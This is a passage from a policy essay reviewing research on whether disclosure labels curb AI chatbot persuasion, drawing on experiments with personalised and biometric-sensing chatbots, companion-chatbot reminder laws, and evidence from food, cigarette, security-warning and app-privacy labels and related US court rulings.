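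Framing the arguments around a person's values and circumstances raised the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%. Adapting the AI's manner had no reliable effect. Participants noticed both kinds of personalisation. Those who got the personalised arguments felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable, so satisfaction surveys would not have detected the influence.

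Personalisation evidently still worked when people noticed it. But Rahman and colleagues did not test a disclosure, and reading one is not quite the same as noticing personalisation. A person who sees that an adviser has considered her circumstances may reasonably see this as good service, especially when nothing suggests that the adviser wants a particular answer. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which personalised messages outperformed generic ones even when people knew about the personalisation.

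Even a disclosure that cancelled the effect of tailoring would leave the rest of a chatbot's influence in place. Rahman and colleagues describe large political experiments in which a model's training and instructions mattered more than what it knew about the listener. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 407 people considered a fictional scenario, so that they would have no prior opinions about it. The results suggest that an AI assistant persuades people more easily than an expert does, even without personalisation. A label that reads "We did not use your personal data" might therefore make users less cautious without good reason.

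### A chatbot that reads a pulse

Unlike a stored profile, a person's emotions can change during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot signals that its users had not chosen to share. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion the person held. In two of them, the model received sensor readings at every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals.

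During the first two conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size. They rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale when it had the readings and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points. The experimenter then told them about the readings. In the last two conversations, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, which could easily be due to chance.

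Across all four conversations, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position, also on a seven-point scale, when it had the readings. They moved at least one point in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The researchers found no clear sign that this difference changed after the disclosure. Knowing about the sensing may have made people think less of the chatbot's arguments without making them harder to persuade.

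Because the study compares each person's conversations with one another, 24 people are enough to detect a large difference but not to measure it precisely. The margin of error around the 1.42-point difference runs from 0.66 to 2.17 points, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

The study is much weaker evidence about disclosure. Everyone learned about the sensing halfway through, because people cannot go back to not knowing, so the later conversations also differed in other ways. Participants may have been tired, or they may have used their best topics first. Average ratings fell from about 3 to about 2, close to the bottom of the scale, which left less room for sensing to make a difference. The margin of error on the shift in opinion was about half a point either way, so even if disclosure had cut the 0.57 points in half, the study would probably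 have missed it. Telling a randomly chosen half of a larger group about the sensing from the start would solve most of these problems.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. It may have become more persuasive simply because it asserted more and asked less. In that case, a notice about heart rate would be accurate but direct people's attention to the wrong thing. One participant who knew about the signals said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

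EU law now requires roughly the notice that these participants got. Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires organisations that use an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, except for some systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. Article 50(3) does not require organisations to explain that they use the readings to choose their arguments.

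The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Wei's headset would probably count, but a chatbot that infers loneliness from typed words alone probably would not, because the content of a message is not biometric data. Yet a message such as "nobody has called me in weeks" reveals more than the person's pulse could. The rule therefore leaves out the kind of emotional adaptation most chatbot users are likely to encounter.

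Wei and colleagues recommend an indicator that shows when a chatbot is using sensor data, a log that auditors can check, and a way to switch the adaptation off without losing the service. The switch may be the most useful, because a user who turns the adaptation off doesn't have to work out which sentences her heartbeat data influenced.

### Reminders that a companion is not human

Much of a companion chatbot's influence may come from its relationship with the user. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes people who shared their problems with AI companions, received support and came to depend on it. Lawmakers have responded with AI-source labels that reappear during use. These labels don't tell users how the companion adapts to them, so they are not targeting disclosures.

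New York has required such reminders since November 2025. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must repeat this at least every three hours if the interaction continues. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), state assembly member Alex Bores said that people know they are using an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process".

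California's SB 243, also passed in 2025, requires less for adults. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, operators must disclose that a companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Users the operator knows are minors always get that notice, along with a reminder every three hours. The text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) says the reminder must encourage them to take a break. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have required the three-hour reminder for all users.

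China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service or work assistants. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 18 requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents this as required only for users who seem dependent, but the full text applies it to everyone. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reads it the same way.

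| | Notice that the companion is an AI | Repeated reminder |
|---|---|---|
| **New York** | Every user, at the start of an interaction, at most once a day | Every user, at least every three hours, that it is not human |
| **California** | Known minors, and anyone whom it could reasonably mislead | Known minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that it is not human |
| **China** | Every user | Every user, after each two hours of continuous use, to watch the time |
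| **China, if the user shows signs of dependence** | Every user | A prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that AI generated the content |

Suppose an adult who knows that her companion is an AI talks to it for two and a half hours every evening. In New York she gets one reminder a day, at the start. In California the app doesn't have to give her any. In China, after two hours, she also gets a reminder about the time. Someone who opens the app thirty times a day for ten minutes each might never trigger a timed reminder in any of the three places, although she may be just as attached.

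China's extra notice for dependent users avoids this problem because it responds to the person's condition. But it requires the company to watch for signs of dependence, and a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to watch closely. The company could also use what it learns to keep people talking. The Chinese rules address that danger separately by forbidding providers to make dependence a goal of the service.

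Just Security reports that Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down user-built characters around the day the rules took effect. Some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives. The reminders are unlikely to have caused the shutdown, since the same rules also brought in safety assessments and a ban on inducing dependence.

### Whether the reminders could do harm

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may not work and could hurt the people they are meant to protect. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway.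 People may even confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could cause distress. Someone who feels that a chatbot is her only support may feel lonelier each time she is reminded that it isn't human. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* expressed something similar without any reminder: "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". In the most extreme case, the two researchers fear that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They point to the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed this wish. One death is reason to take the danger seriously, but it isn't enough to establish that a reminder would cause or prevent harm.

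Bores and these critics both accept that users know they are talking to an AI, but they disagree about what happens when a notice reminds them. Bores expects the reminder to weaken the attachment, while the critics expect it to hurt users or do nothing. The British chatbot experiment can't settle this, because its participants had only one short political conversation with a chatbot they had never used before. Picture warnings on cigarettes show that a reminder of a known fact can change behaviour, but they worked partly by provoking unpleasant feelings, which is what worries the critics here.

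No trial of these reminders appears to have been published. New York, California and China have required them without evidence from companion users that they reduce dependence, and the critics have no trial showing that they cause harm. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them.

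The nearest available trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), tested companion use itself. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. People who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. A reminder might interrupt that process, but the trial didn't include one.

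*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a longer study, which followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using them for company may have made the loneliness worse. The study did not assign people to use chatbots, so something else in their lives could explain the link. If the finding is right, many of the people who see the reminders will be the isolated users the critics have in mind.

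A useful trial would randomly assign existing users of AI companions to New York's reminder, a reminder only about time, or no reminder, and follow their loneliness, distress and hours of use for several months. It would need safeguards for people in crisis, including a way to pause the reminders. The time reminder should be tested separately because it can interrupt a long session without telling a lonely person that her companion isn't real. Following users for several months would also show whether they stop noticing the reminders.

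The same trial could test an intent disclosure. None of the three laws requires operators to tell users that they designed a companion to prolong conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's aim weakened its influence, but disclosing that it was an AI did not. It is unknown whether that would hold for someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year. That person might feel betrayed and leave, or might forgive the companion, as people often forgive those they are attached to.

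## Which label designs work, and for how long

New York's companion reminder must appear at least every three hours, but the law can't make users keep reading it. Whether they do probably depends on what it looks like, how often it changes and whether they have ever learned anything useful from it. Most of the evidence on these design choices comes from food and cigarette packets, and very little comes from AI. Some comes from browsers, news feeds and app stores, where notices appear on a screen as a chatbot's would.

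### Numbers or a verdict

Interpretive labels show whether a food's nutrient levels are healthy, while facts panels only list the amounts. In *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, Song, Brown and colleagues (2021) combined 134 studies of interpretive labels in a network meta-analysis, which can compare two labels that no study tested side by side through a shared control group. Traffic lights reduced the energy in what people bought by 6.5%, and warnings such as Chile's octagons reduced it by 12.9%.

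Both figures are far above the 1.8% that Cochrane found for calorie numbers, but 95% of the studies in the review were done in laboratories, where people often choose from a pretend shop. Song and colleagues also rated more than two-thirds of the studies at high risk of bias. The advantage of warnings over traffic lights is uncertain too. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* (Evans, O'Flaherty and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 6.4%, with a margin of error from 0.4% to 12.5%. The paper also cites a study of actual purchases in Chile, where the energy content of purchases fell by 8.3% after the octagons and the advertising restrictions took effect together.

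Most of the studies compared an interpretive label with no label, so they don't show that a verdict works better than a number. *Effects of front-of-package nutrition labelling systems on objective understanding and purchase intention* reports a trial in El Salvador that tested both. The 1,204 participants looked at pictures of invented products and said which they would buy. The odds of picking the least harmful product more often were 2.2 times as high with octagons, and 1.5 times as high with traffic lights, as with no label. Labels that gave the share of a daily amount as a number made no clear difference.

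In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a front-of-package box that rates saturated fat, sodium and added sugar separately as low, medium or high. According to Trumbo and Drewnowski (2026), in *What is the Likely Impact of the Proposed Food and Drug Administration*, less than 5% of the recommended daily value per serving would count as low and 20% as high.

The FDA's proposed box may not help much. Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, gave 5,636 American adults $35 to spend in a simulated online shop with about 5,300 products. Some saw labels modelled on the FDA's design. Others saw only labels like those many American shops already use, which give stars to healthier products and leave the rest blank. The FDA-style labels made no measurable difference to how healthy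 the baskets were, and the margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. A label that graded every product from "poor" to "best" improved baskets by 2.4 points.

The FDA-style labels and the graded labels were both coloured and appeared on every product. The difference is most likely because one overall grade is easier to use than three ratings that may conflict. "High in" warnings didn't significantly improve the overall score either, although people who saw them bought slightly fewer products high in sugar, salt or saturated fat. This effect looks weaker than the 12.9% in the meta-analysis, partly because the comparison group already had star labels.

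Colour seems to matter less when a label already gives an overall score. *Big picture vs. small details* reports that colour improved people's ratings of healthiness more on labels that listed separate nutrients than on star ratings, presumably because the stars already summarised how healthy the food was.

Mayne (2026), who used to work at the FDA, wrote in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* that the agency had still not finalised its proposal by 3 December 2026. The day before, the Trump administration had released a draft definition of ultra-processed food. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the definition could inform front-of-pack labels, according to *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods* (Zimmerman, 2026).

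A facts panel for a shopping assistant might list how often the assistant made false claims in tests, and an interpretive label might turn that figure into a grade from A to E. Research on food labels favours the grade, though no published experiment appears to have compared the two on AI. A regulator would also find a grade for honesty harder to defend than one for sugar. An intent disclosure, such as "We told this assistant to sell you the shoe", largely avoids these problems because it has no figure to interpret or grade to dispute.

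### Words, pictures and a warning on every cigarette

Pictures made cigarette warnings more noticeable and prompted more attempts to quit, but they don't seem to do the same for food. Song and colleagues found no difference in behaviour between text-only warnings and warnings with a picture or symbol, such as a decayed tooth or a stop sign.

Picture warnings do not always help, even on tobacco. Pang and colleagues describe surveys in which Malaysia's switch to picture warnings improved smokers' responses on five of six measures, including whether they noticed the warnings and thought about quitting. New text warnings in China improved only two of the six. When India replaced a symbolic scorpion on smokeless tobacco with picture warnings, users' responses did not improve on any measure.

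Britain and Norway both replaced branded cigarette packs with plain ones. Britain introduced new picture warnings at the same time, covering 65% of the front and back, while Norway kept its old, smaller warnings, which had only text on the front. *The Response of Smokers to Health Warnings on Packs* (Moodie, Best and colleagues, 2021) found that British smokers then noticed, read and thought about the warnings more, while Norwegian smokers did so less than before. Plain packaging evidently wasn't enough to make smokers pay more attention to an old warning. The comparison cannot separate the effects of size, pictures and novelty, because Britain changed all three together.

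In 2024 Canada became the first country to require warnings on individual cigarettes, starting with the king-size ones that make up about 70% of legal sales. Smokers can see a warning on the filter paper even when the pack is in their pocket.

In *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings*, Hackworth, Sun and colleagues (2025) surveyed smokers and found that the share who said any of their cigarettes in the past month had carried a warning rose from 58% in May to 73% in August. They also had a separate group fill in a short diary every evening for two weeks at a time. The share who mentioned seeing a warning on a cigarette that day rose from 6% in February to 16% in August.

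The two methods gave such different results partly because their questions differed. The survey asked directly about messages on cigarettes, while the diary asked whether people had noticed any information about the harms of smoking and, if so, where. The diary probably better reflects what smokers remember, and by that measure most daily smokers did not recall the warnings on cigarettes, even though many had held a cigarette with a warning on it several times that day.

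Motivation to quit and the share of smokers who had resisted a cigarette also rose slightly in the surveys, but not in the diaries. There was no comparison group, and Canada updated its pack warnings in the same year, so the increases in the surveys are weak evidence that the new placement changed behaviour.

A chatbot notice can appear in the middle of the conversation, much like a warning printed on the cigarette itself. The Canadian diaries suggest that this placement alone won't make people think about the notice. Adding a picture seems even less promising, because no obvious image conveys a hidden sales target the way a diseased lung conveys what smoking does.

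### How fast warnings fade

Pang and colleagues found that cigarette warnings lose effectiveness over time whatever their format. In one of the surveys they reviewed, Canada's picture warnings faded faster than American text warnings but started out so much stronger that they remained more effective throughout. A regulator should therefore care more about how much effect a design still has after several years than about how quickly it fades.

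Evidence is mixed on whether changing the warnings keeps them effective. Li and colleagues followed smokers in Australia, Canada and Britain and found that warnings lost impact in all three countries. Alternating two sets of warnings did not appear to slow the decline, and the size of the warning may have mattered more, but with only three countries to compare, the researchers could not isolate the effect of alternating. Pang and colleagues also describe a study which found that smokers' sense of risk increased after Mexico put new pictures of the same diseases on its packs.

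British smokers' responses to the warnings had weakened two years after plain packs became compulsory, but were still stronger than before the new warnings were introduced. By then, about half of the original participants had left the study and some of the others had stopped smoking, so part of the decline may reflect a change in who was answering.

Nobody has measured wear-out as carefully for food labels. Evans and colleagues predict that compulsory food warnings would lower adult obesity in England by 4.4 percentage points over 20 years (range 0.1 to 10.8). They had no evidence on how the effect changes over time, so they assumed that shoppers would respond as strongly in the last year as in the first. If the effect fades as it does for cigarette warnings, their estimate is too high, unless manufacturers make up the difference by changing more recipes.

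Computer security warnings are closer to a chatbot notice because they interrupt someone who is trying to do something else. A 2018 study by the information systems researcher Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking over a working week, then tested warnings on people's phones for three weeks. Attention fell as people saw the same warning again, and it recovered only partly overnight. Over the three weeks, people became less likely to heed the warnings. Warnings that changed their appearance each time lost less of their effect.

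This result seems to conflict with the cigarette surveys, perhaps because the phone warnings varied much more. They changed every time, whereas a smoker whose country alternates two sets of warnings can see the same ones for months. A chatbot notice could change as often as the phone warnings did, at almost no cost.

People can also learn to dismiss a warning because it is usually wrong or irrelevant. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users of Google Chrome clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear when nothing is wrong. They clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. Firefox users clicked past only 33% of certificate warnings, which took more effort to dismiss in that browser. People still responded to some kinds of warning, and a warning's design affected how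 easily they ignored it.

A new layout would do little about this kind of dismissal. If the same notice appears above a soup recipe and above a sales pitch for insurance, users will learn from the recipe that they can ignore it. A notice that appears only when the chatbot has something to sell would keep more of its meaning, but users would then take its absence to mean that the chatbot has nothing to sell.

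### What people infer from a missing label

Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand named this problem the implied truth effect in 2020. When some false headlines carry a warning, people may assume that someone has checked the unlabelled headlines and found nothing wrong.

In one of their experiments, people who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When the researchers stamped "false" on some of these headlines, people would consider sharing only 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the rest. The labels would therefore reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only if they covered more than about a third of them ((36.2 − 29.8) ÷ (36.2 − 16.1) ≈ 0.32). This assumes that the effect on unlabelled headlines stays the same however many carry a label. That effect would probably shrink if labels were so rare that people did not expect them.

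Voluntary food labels have a similar effect. Song and colleagues cite evidence that shoppers judge products without a front-of-pack label to be healthier, even though they may be less healthy. In Australia and New Zealand, manufacturers mostly left the Health Star Rating off their unhealthy products, so shoppers should have been suspicious of products without it.

The effect has appeared with AI images, where labels on AI-made pictures made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated by other pictures. It could also affect European consumers, because the EU's text rule does not cover most advertising copy and articles that a human editor has reviewed. A reader who is used to seeing AI labels on some text may conclude that a person wrote the rest.

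Labelling the good cases as well as the bad ones can help. When Pennycook and his colleagues stamped "true" on some true headlines as well as "false" on some false ones, people were willing to share only 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, less than when there were no labels. This is likely because people took a missing stamp to mean only that nobody had checked the headline. The equivalent for shopping assistants would be a notice on every assistant, including a notice that no company pays for its recommendations where that is true. Nobody appears to have tested this on chatbots.

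### When companies fill in their own labels

Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020, and Google introduced a similar section for Android apps in 2022. The labels summarise what data an app collects and why. Developers fill them in themselves, and neither company promises users that it has verified the answers.

In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind Firefox, compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies. It judged nearly 80% of the labels false or misleading. Mozilla did not examine what data the apps sent, so an app whose label and policy were both wrong could still have passed.

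Honest developers also produce inaccurate labels. For a study published in 2022, Tianshi Li and colleagues interviewed 12 iPhone developers and watched them fill in their labels. Some reported too little and others too much, because they misunderstood Apple's definitions or did not know what data other companies' code in their apps collected. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each mistake is.

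Chatbot operators are in much the same position. A shop that builds its assistant on another company's model knows what instructions it wrote, but may not know whether training has made the model flatter customers or favour well-known brands. If asked to describe how its assistant persuades people, the shop could confidently write an inaccurate label, as happened with apps.

An operator's written instructions are easier to report accurately, because software can copy them into the notice automatically. This prevents the operator from misremembering or embellishing them. A regulator would still need to test the assistant's behaviour, but it would know that the notice matched the instructions.

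### Attaching the rebuttal to the message

Most labels work only when they appear alongside the message. In *Poison Parasite Counter*, Cialdini, Lasky-Fink and colleagues tried to avoid this limit by placing a rebuttal once on a close copy of a misleading advertisement. They expected people who later saw the real advertisement to remember the rebuttal, because the two advertisements looked alike.

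In the first test, 297 people saw an advertisement for an invented politician and, several screens later, a reply accusing him of dishonesty. Half saw the reply written over a copy of his advertisement, and half saw the same points in a different design. Everyone then saw the original advertisement again. People who had seen the reply written over the copy rated their likelihood of voting for him 0.62 points lower on a five-point scale than people who had seen the other design.

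A second test, with 713 people, showed that memory was probably the reason. When the researchers asked about the politician straight after the reply, the two designs worked equally well. The copy was better only after people had looked at other material and then seen the original advertisement again. Across seven tests with 3,678 people, Cialdini and colleagues also found effects on real donations to actual candidates. However, the first two tests took only about 15 minutes each, much less time than an election campaign.

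This design could suit labels that tend to lose their effect with repetition, because each new showing of the advertisement reminds viewers of the rebuttal. It also doesn't need the advertiser's cooperation. A consumer group could publish a copy of a shopping assistant's window, with its name, colours and a typical line about low stock, and write over it that the shortage is invented.

A chatbot is harder to copy than an advertisement because its conversations vary. The rebuttal would have to copy features that stay the same, such as the chatbot's name or a sales phrase it often repeats, and no one seems to have tested whether these are enough to remind users of the rebuttal. The technique would presumably also work against an honest company. Warnings about political bias made ChatGPT's accurate corrections less persuasive, and a rebuttal that copied a company's chat window could have the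 same effect each time a user opened the real one.

### What American courts allow

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what the government can make companies print. If a disclosure is "purely factual and uncontroversial", courts use a lenient test from Zauderer, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Under that test, the government has to show that the disclosure is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. For other disclosures, courts generally apply at least the stricter Central Hudson test, under which the government must prove that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and restricts speech no more than necessary.

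Picture warnings on cigarettes have divided the courts because they are both factual and upsetting. Smith (2024), in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration*, describes two rulings from 2012. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law that requires picture warnings. It said that a picture of a smoker's lungs can be accurate and that frightening people does not turn a fact into an opinion. The D.C. Circuit struck down the FDA's first set of pictures, which included a dead body and a crying woman. It thought that consumers could misinterpret the pictures and that they were mainly meant to provoke emotion, so it applied a stricter test. The FDA failed that test because it lacked evidence that the pictures would reduce smoking.

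When the FDA tried again in 2020, it no longer claimed that the warnings would make people quit, only that they would improve public understanding of the harm. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that the new pictures were factual and uncontroversial, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The rule has still not taken effect. In August 2026, *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration* (Willett, 2026) upheld an order postponing it, because the FDA probably had no power to require eleven warnings when Congress had listed nine. A court in Georgia had cancelled the whole rule in 2025 because the agency failed to disclose key data while drafting it, and that decision is under appeal. The FDA would have to get both orders overturned for the rule to take effect. For now, American cigarette packs carry text warnings from 1984 that cover about 5% of the surface.

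In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Califf (2026), who led the FDA during part of this dispute, points out that the agency estimated the rule would cost industry up to $1.6 billion but never estimated how many lives it would save. That omission fits the legal argument but is scientifically awkward, because pictures in Brewer's trial changed what smokers did more than what they believed. The FDA therefore had to defend the warnings by their effect on beliefs, for which that trial gives less support.

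A label can also fail because the facts are in dispute. Mayne expects this problem with any compulsory "ultra-processed" label. Nutrition experts disagree about the definition, most of the evidence concerns whole diets rather than single products, and the administration says its draft does not determine whether the foods are harmful.

Courts have begun to apply the same principles to AI. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes. The law required satirical videos to carry a label in letters as large as the largest other text in the video. The judge noted that such a label could fill the whole screen.

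These cases suggest that a label stating a plain fact, such as "this assistant earns a commission on these shoes", would be much easier to defend than one the company would dispute, such as "this assistant may manipulate you". A label quoting the operator's instructions also looks factual, but a company might argue that publishing them reveals trade secrets, and courts do not seem to have settled that question.

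### A notice for a shopping assistant

Suppose an assistant earns a commission on one brand of running shoe, and its operator has told it to recommend that brand first and stress that stock is low. A notice based on this evidence might read: "The maker of Fleet shoes pays us for each sale. We told this assistant to recommend them first and to mention low stock." The notice would link to the full instructions.

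| Design choice | Main support | Tested on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclose the payment and the instructions** | An intent disclosure halved the attitude shift in the British experiment | On a political chatbot, but not on a shopping assistant |
| **Use plain sentences, with no score or picture** | Food shoppers struggle with numbers, and pictures on food warnings add little | Untested |
| **Show a card before the first message** | Almost everyone in the British experiment remembered the label | In a single conversation only |
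| **Repeat it before payment, in a changing layout** | Security warnings that changed their appearance lost less effect | Untested |
| **Put a notice on every shopping assistant** | Unlabelled headlines gained credibility when others had warnings | Untested |
| **Copy the instructions automatically and test behaviour** | Developers often got their own privacy labels wrong | Untested |

The wording is much shorter than the British card, which a shopper in a hurry would close immediately. But shortening the card could remove whatever made it work, so researchers should test the two sentences against the full card. They should also test the reference to low stock separately, because it tells shoppers what to watch for but may lead them to assume that every other claim the assistant makes is neutral.

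The card should appear the first time someone uses the assistant and again whenever the sponsor or the instructions change. If it appeared every day, regular users would learn to close it without reading it. A shopper can still change her mind when she sees the reminder before payment, but by then she may have settled on the shoe and just want to finish. A trial could assign shoppers to see a card at every visit, a card at the first visit only, or a card at the first visit plus the reminder before payment, and compare what they buy over three months.

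Someone other than the operator should also check the notice. The operator's software could send each new version of the assistant's instructions to a regulator, which would compare them with what shoppers see. Testers posing as customers would look for behaviour that the instructions do not mention, such as disparaging other brands, and the company that trained the model would have to help explain any they found. The testers should also ask the assistant whether anyone pays for its recommendations. A false "no" should count as a breach even when the notice is on the screen, because some users will ask the assistant instead of reading it.

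## When disclosure takes the place of stronger protection

An accurate notice about a shopping assistant's commission could leave shoppers less protected if legislators settled for it instead of banning paid recommendations as they had planned. Chater and Loewenstein fear this kind of displacement, which can happen in several ways. The law that requires a label can block other laws. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest can feel free to give worse advice. The public can lose interest in stronger rules once a label is on offer. American cigarette law is a clear example of a labelling law that blocked others, but experiments on advisers and on public opinion have produced conflicting results.

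### How a cigarette warning blocked other rules

In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking was a serious enough hazard to require action. The Federal Trade Commission responded with a rule requiring every cigarette pack and advertisement to say that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Several states also began to regulate cigarette labels and advertising.

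Before the Commission enforced its rule, Congress passed the labelling act of July 1965, which required a milder caution, on packs only. The act also barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until July 1969, any health statement in advertisements. Lawyers call it pre-emption when a federal law overrides state law in this way. *Supreme Court Rules Cigarette Labeling Act Preempts Some State Tort Law Claims* (Stevens, 1992), the main opinion in Cipollone v. Liggett, says that Congress had in effect adopted half of the Commission's rule.

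The tobacco companies had wanted something like this. *Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels* (2020) examines their internal records from 1964, which were secret at the time. Within days of the Surgeon General's report, the companies were discussing how a warning on the pack could help them in court. Their lawyers also discussed drafting a law to stop other agencies from requiring warnings. The paper is hardly neutral, since it argues that juries should hear this history, but its evidence comes from the companies' own records. According to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, the first proposed warnings named cancer, heart disease and death, and the industry used political pressure to get the vaguer wording.

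A warning helps a tobacco company in court because a smoker who has seen it will struggle to argue that she wasn't told of the risk. Daynard and Gottlieb, in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*, call blaming the smoker a cornerstone of the industry's defence, which succeeded in nearly every individual lawsuit from the 1950s to the mid-1990s. Rose Cipollone, whose family's case reached the Supreme Court, started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. The jury found that the manufacturer Liggett had failed in its duty to warn her before 1966. But it also found that she had knowingly taken the risk and was 80% responsible, so her estate received no damages.

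In 1969 Congress changed the wording of the cigarette warning from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous" and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. It also widened the pre-emption clause, so that states could not impose any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of correctly labelled cigarettes.

In Cipollone, seven of the nine justices agreed that the 1965 act had left smokers free to sue for damages. The court split over the 1969 clause. Three justices thought it blocked none of the family's claims and two thought it blocked all of them. Justice Stevens and three others thought it blocked some, and their position decided the case.

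| Claim about conduct after the 1969 act | Result |
|---|---|
| **Advertisements should have carried more or clearer warnings** | Blocked |
| **Advertisements undermined the official warning** | Blocked |
| **The company lied about important facts in its advertisements** | Allowed |
| **The company broke an explicit promise about safety** | Allowed |
| **Companies conspired to mislead people about the dangers** | Allowed |
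| **The company was careless in testing or research** | Allowed |

The bar on lawsuits over undermining the warning would matter most for AI, because a chatbot can dispute its own label. Under a law worded like the 1969 act, users could still sue if the chatbot falsely claimed to be impartial, but they probably couldn't sue because it tried to make them ignore the label.

The clause kept blocking other rules for decades. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009) explains that the Court saw the ban as a state rule based on smoking and health, even though it governed the location of advertisements rather than their content. States could still ban sales to minors and smoking in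 public places. In 2008 the Court ruled five to four that smokers could sue for fraud over "light" cigarettes. In 2009 Congress gave states back some power over the placement of cigarette advertising.

### Why the label and the shield can come apart

None of this protection came from the warning itself. Stevens notes that a required warning doesn't automatically override other law, citing a 1986 act that stopped states from requiring their own warnings about smokeless tobacco but explicitly preserved people's right to sue.

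The makers of smokeless tobacco also had a motive for seeking a federal label. By January 1986, 26 states had passed laws requiring warnings, according to *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, and the industry negotiated for a single federal warning that could override them. There is a reasonable argument for a uniform label, because a company selling the same tin nationwide can't easily print a different warning for each state. But that argument doesn't explain why a labelling law should also stop a state from keeping billboards away from playgrounds.

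The argument is even weaker for chatbots, because an operator usually knows roughly where a user is and can show different notices in different states at little cost. A national law that required chatbots to identify themselves as AI and barred every other state rule on AI persuasion would benefit operators far more than users. Users would get a notice that has had almost no effect in experiments, and states would lose the power to ban paid steering.

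California's bot law protects companies much less than the 1969 cigarette act does. Its duties add to those in other laws, so an operator whose labelled bot makes false claims about a product can still be sued for fraud.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Even if no other law changes, disclosure can also weaken protection by making advisers less careful. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins. Some participants, the estimators, guessed how much money was in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. Others, the advisers, had better information about the jar and suggested a value to the estimators.

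The experiment had three versions. In the first, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the second, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the estimator did not know this. In the third, advisers had the same incentive as in the second, but a handwritten note told the estimator about it.

Advisers suggested values of about $16 on average when they were paid for accuracy, $20 when they had a hidden conflict and $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators who read the disclosure did not lower the suggested values enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict, while their advisers earned more.

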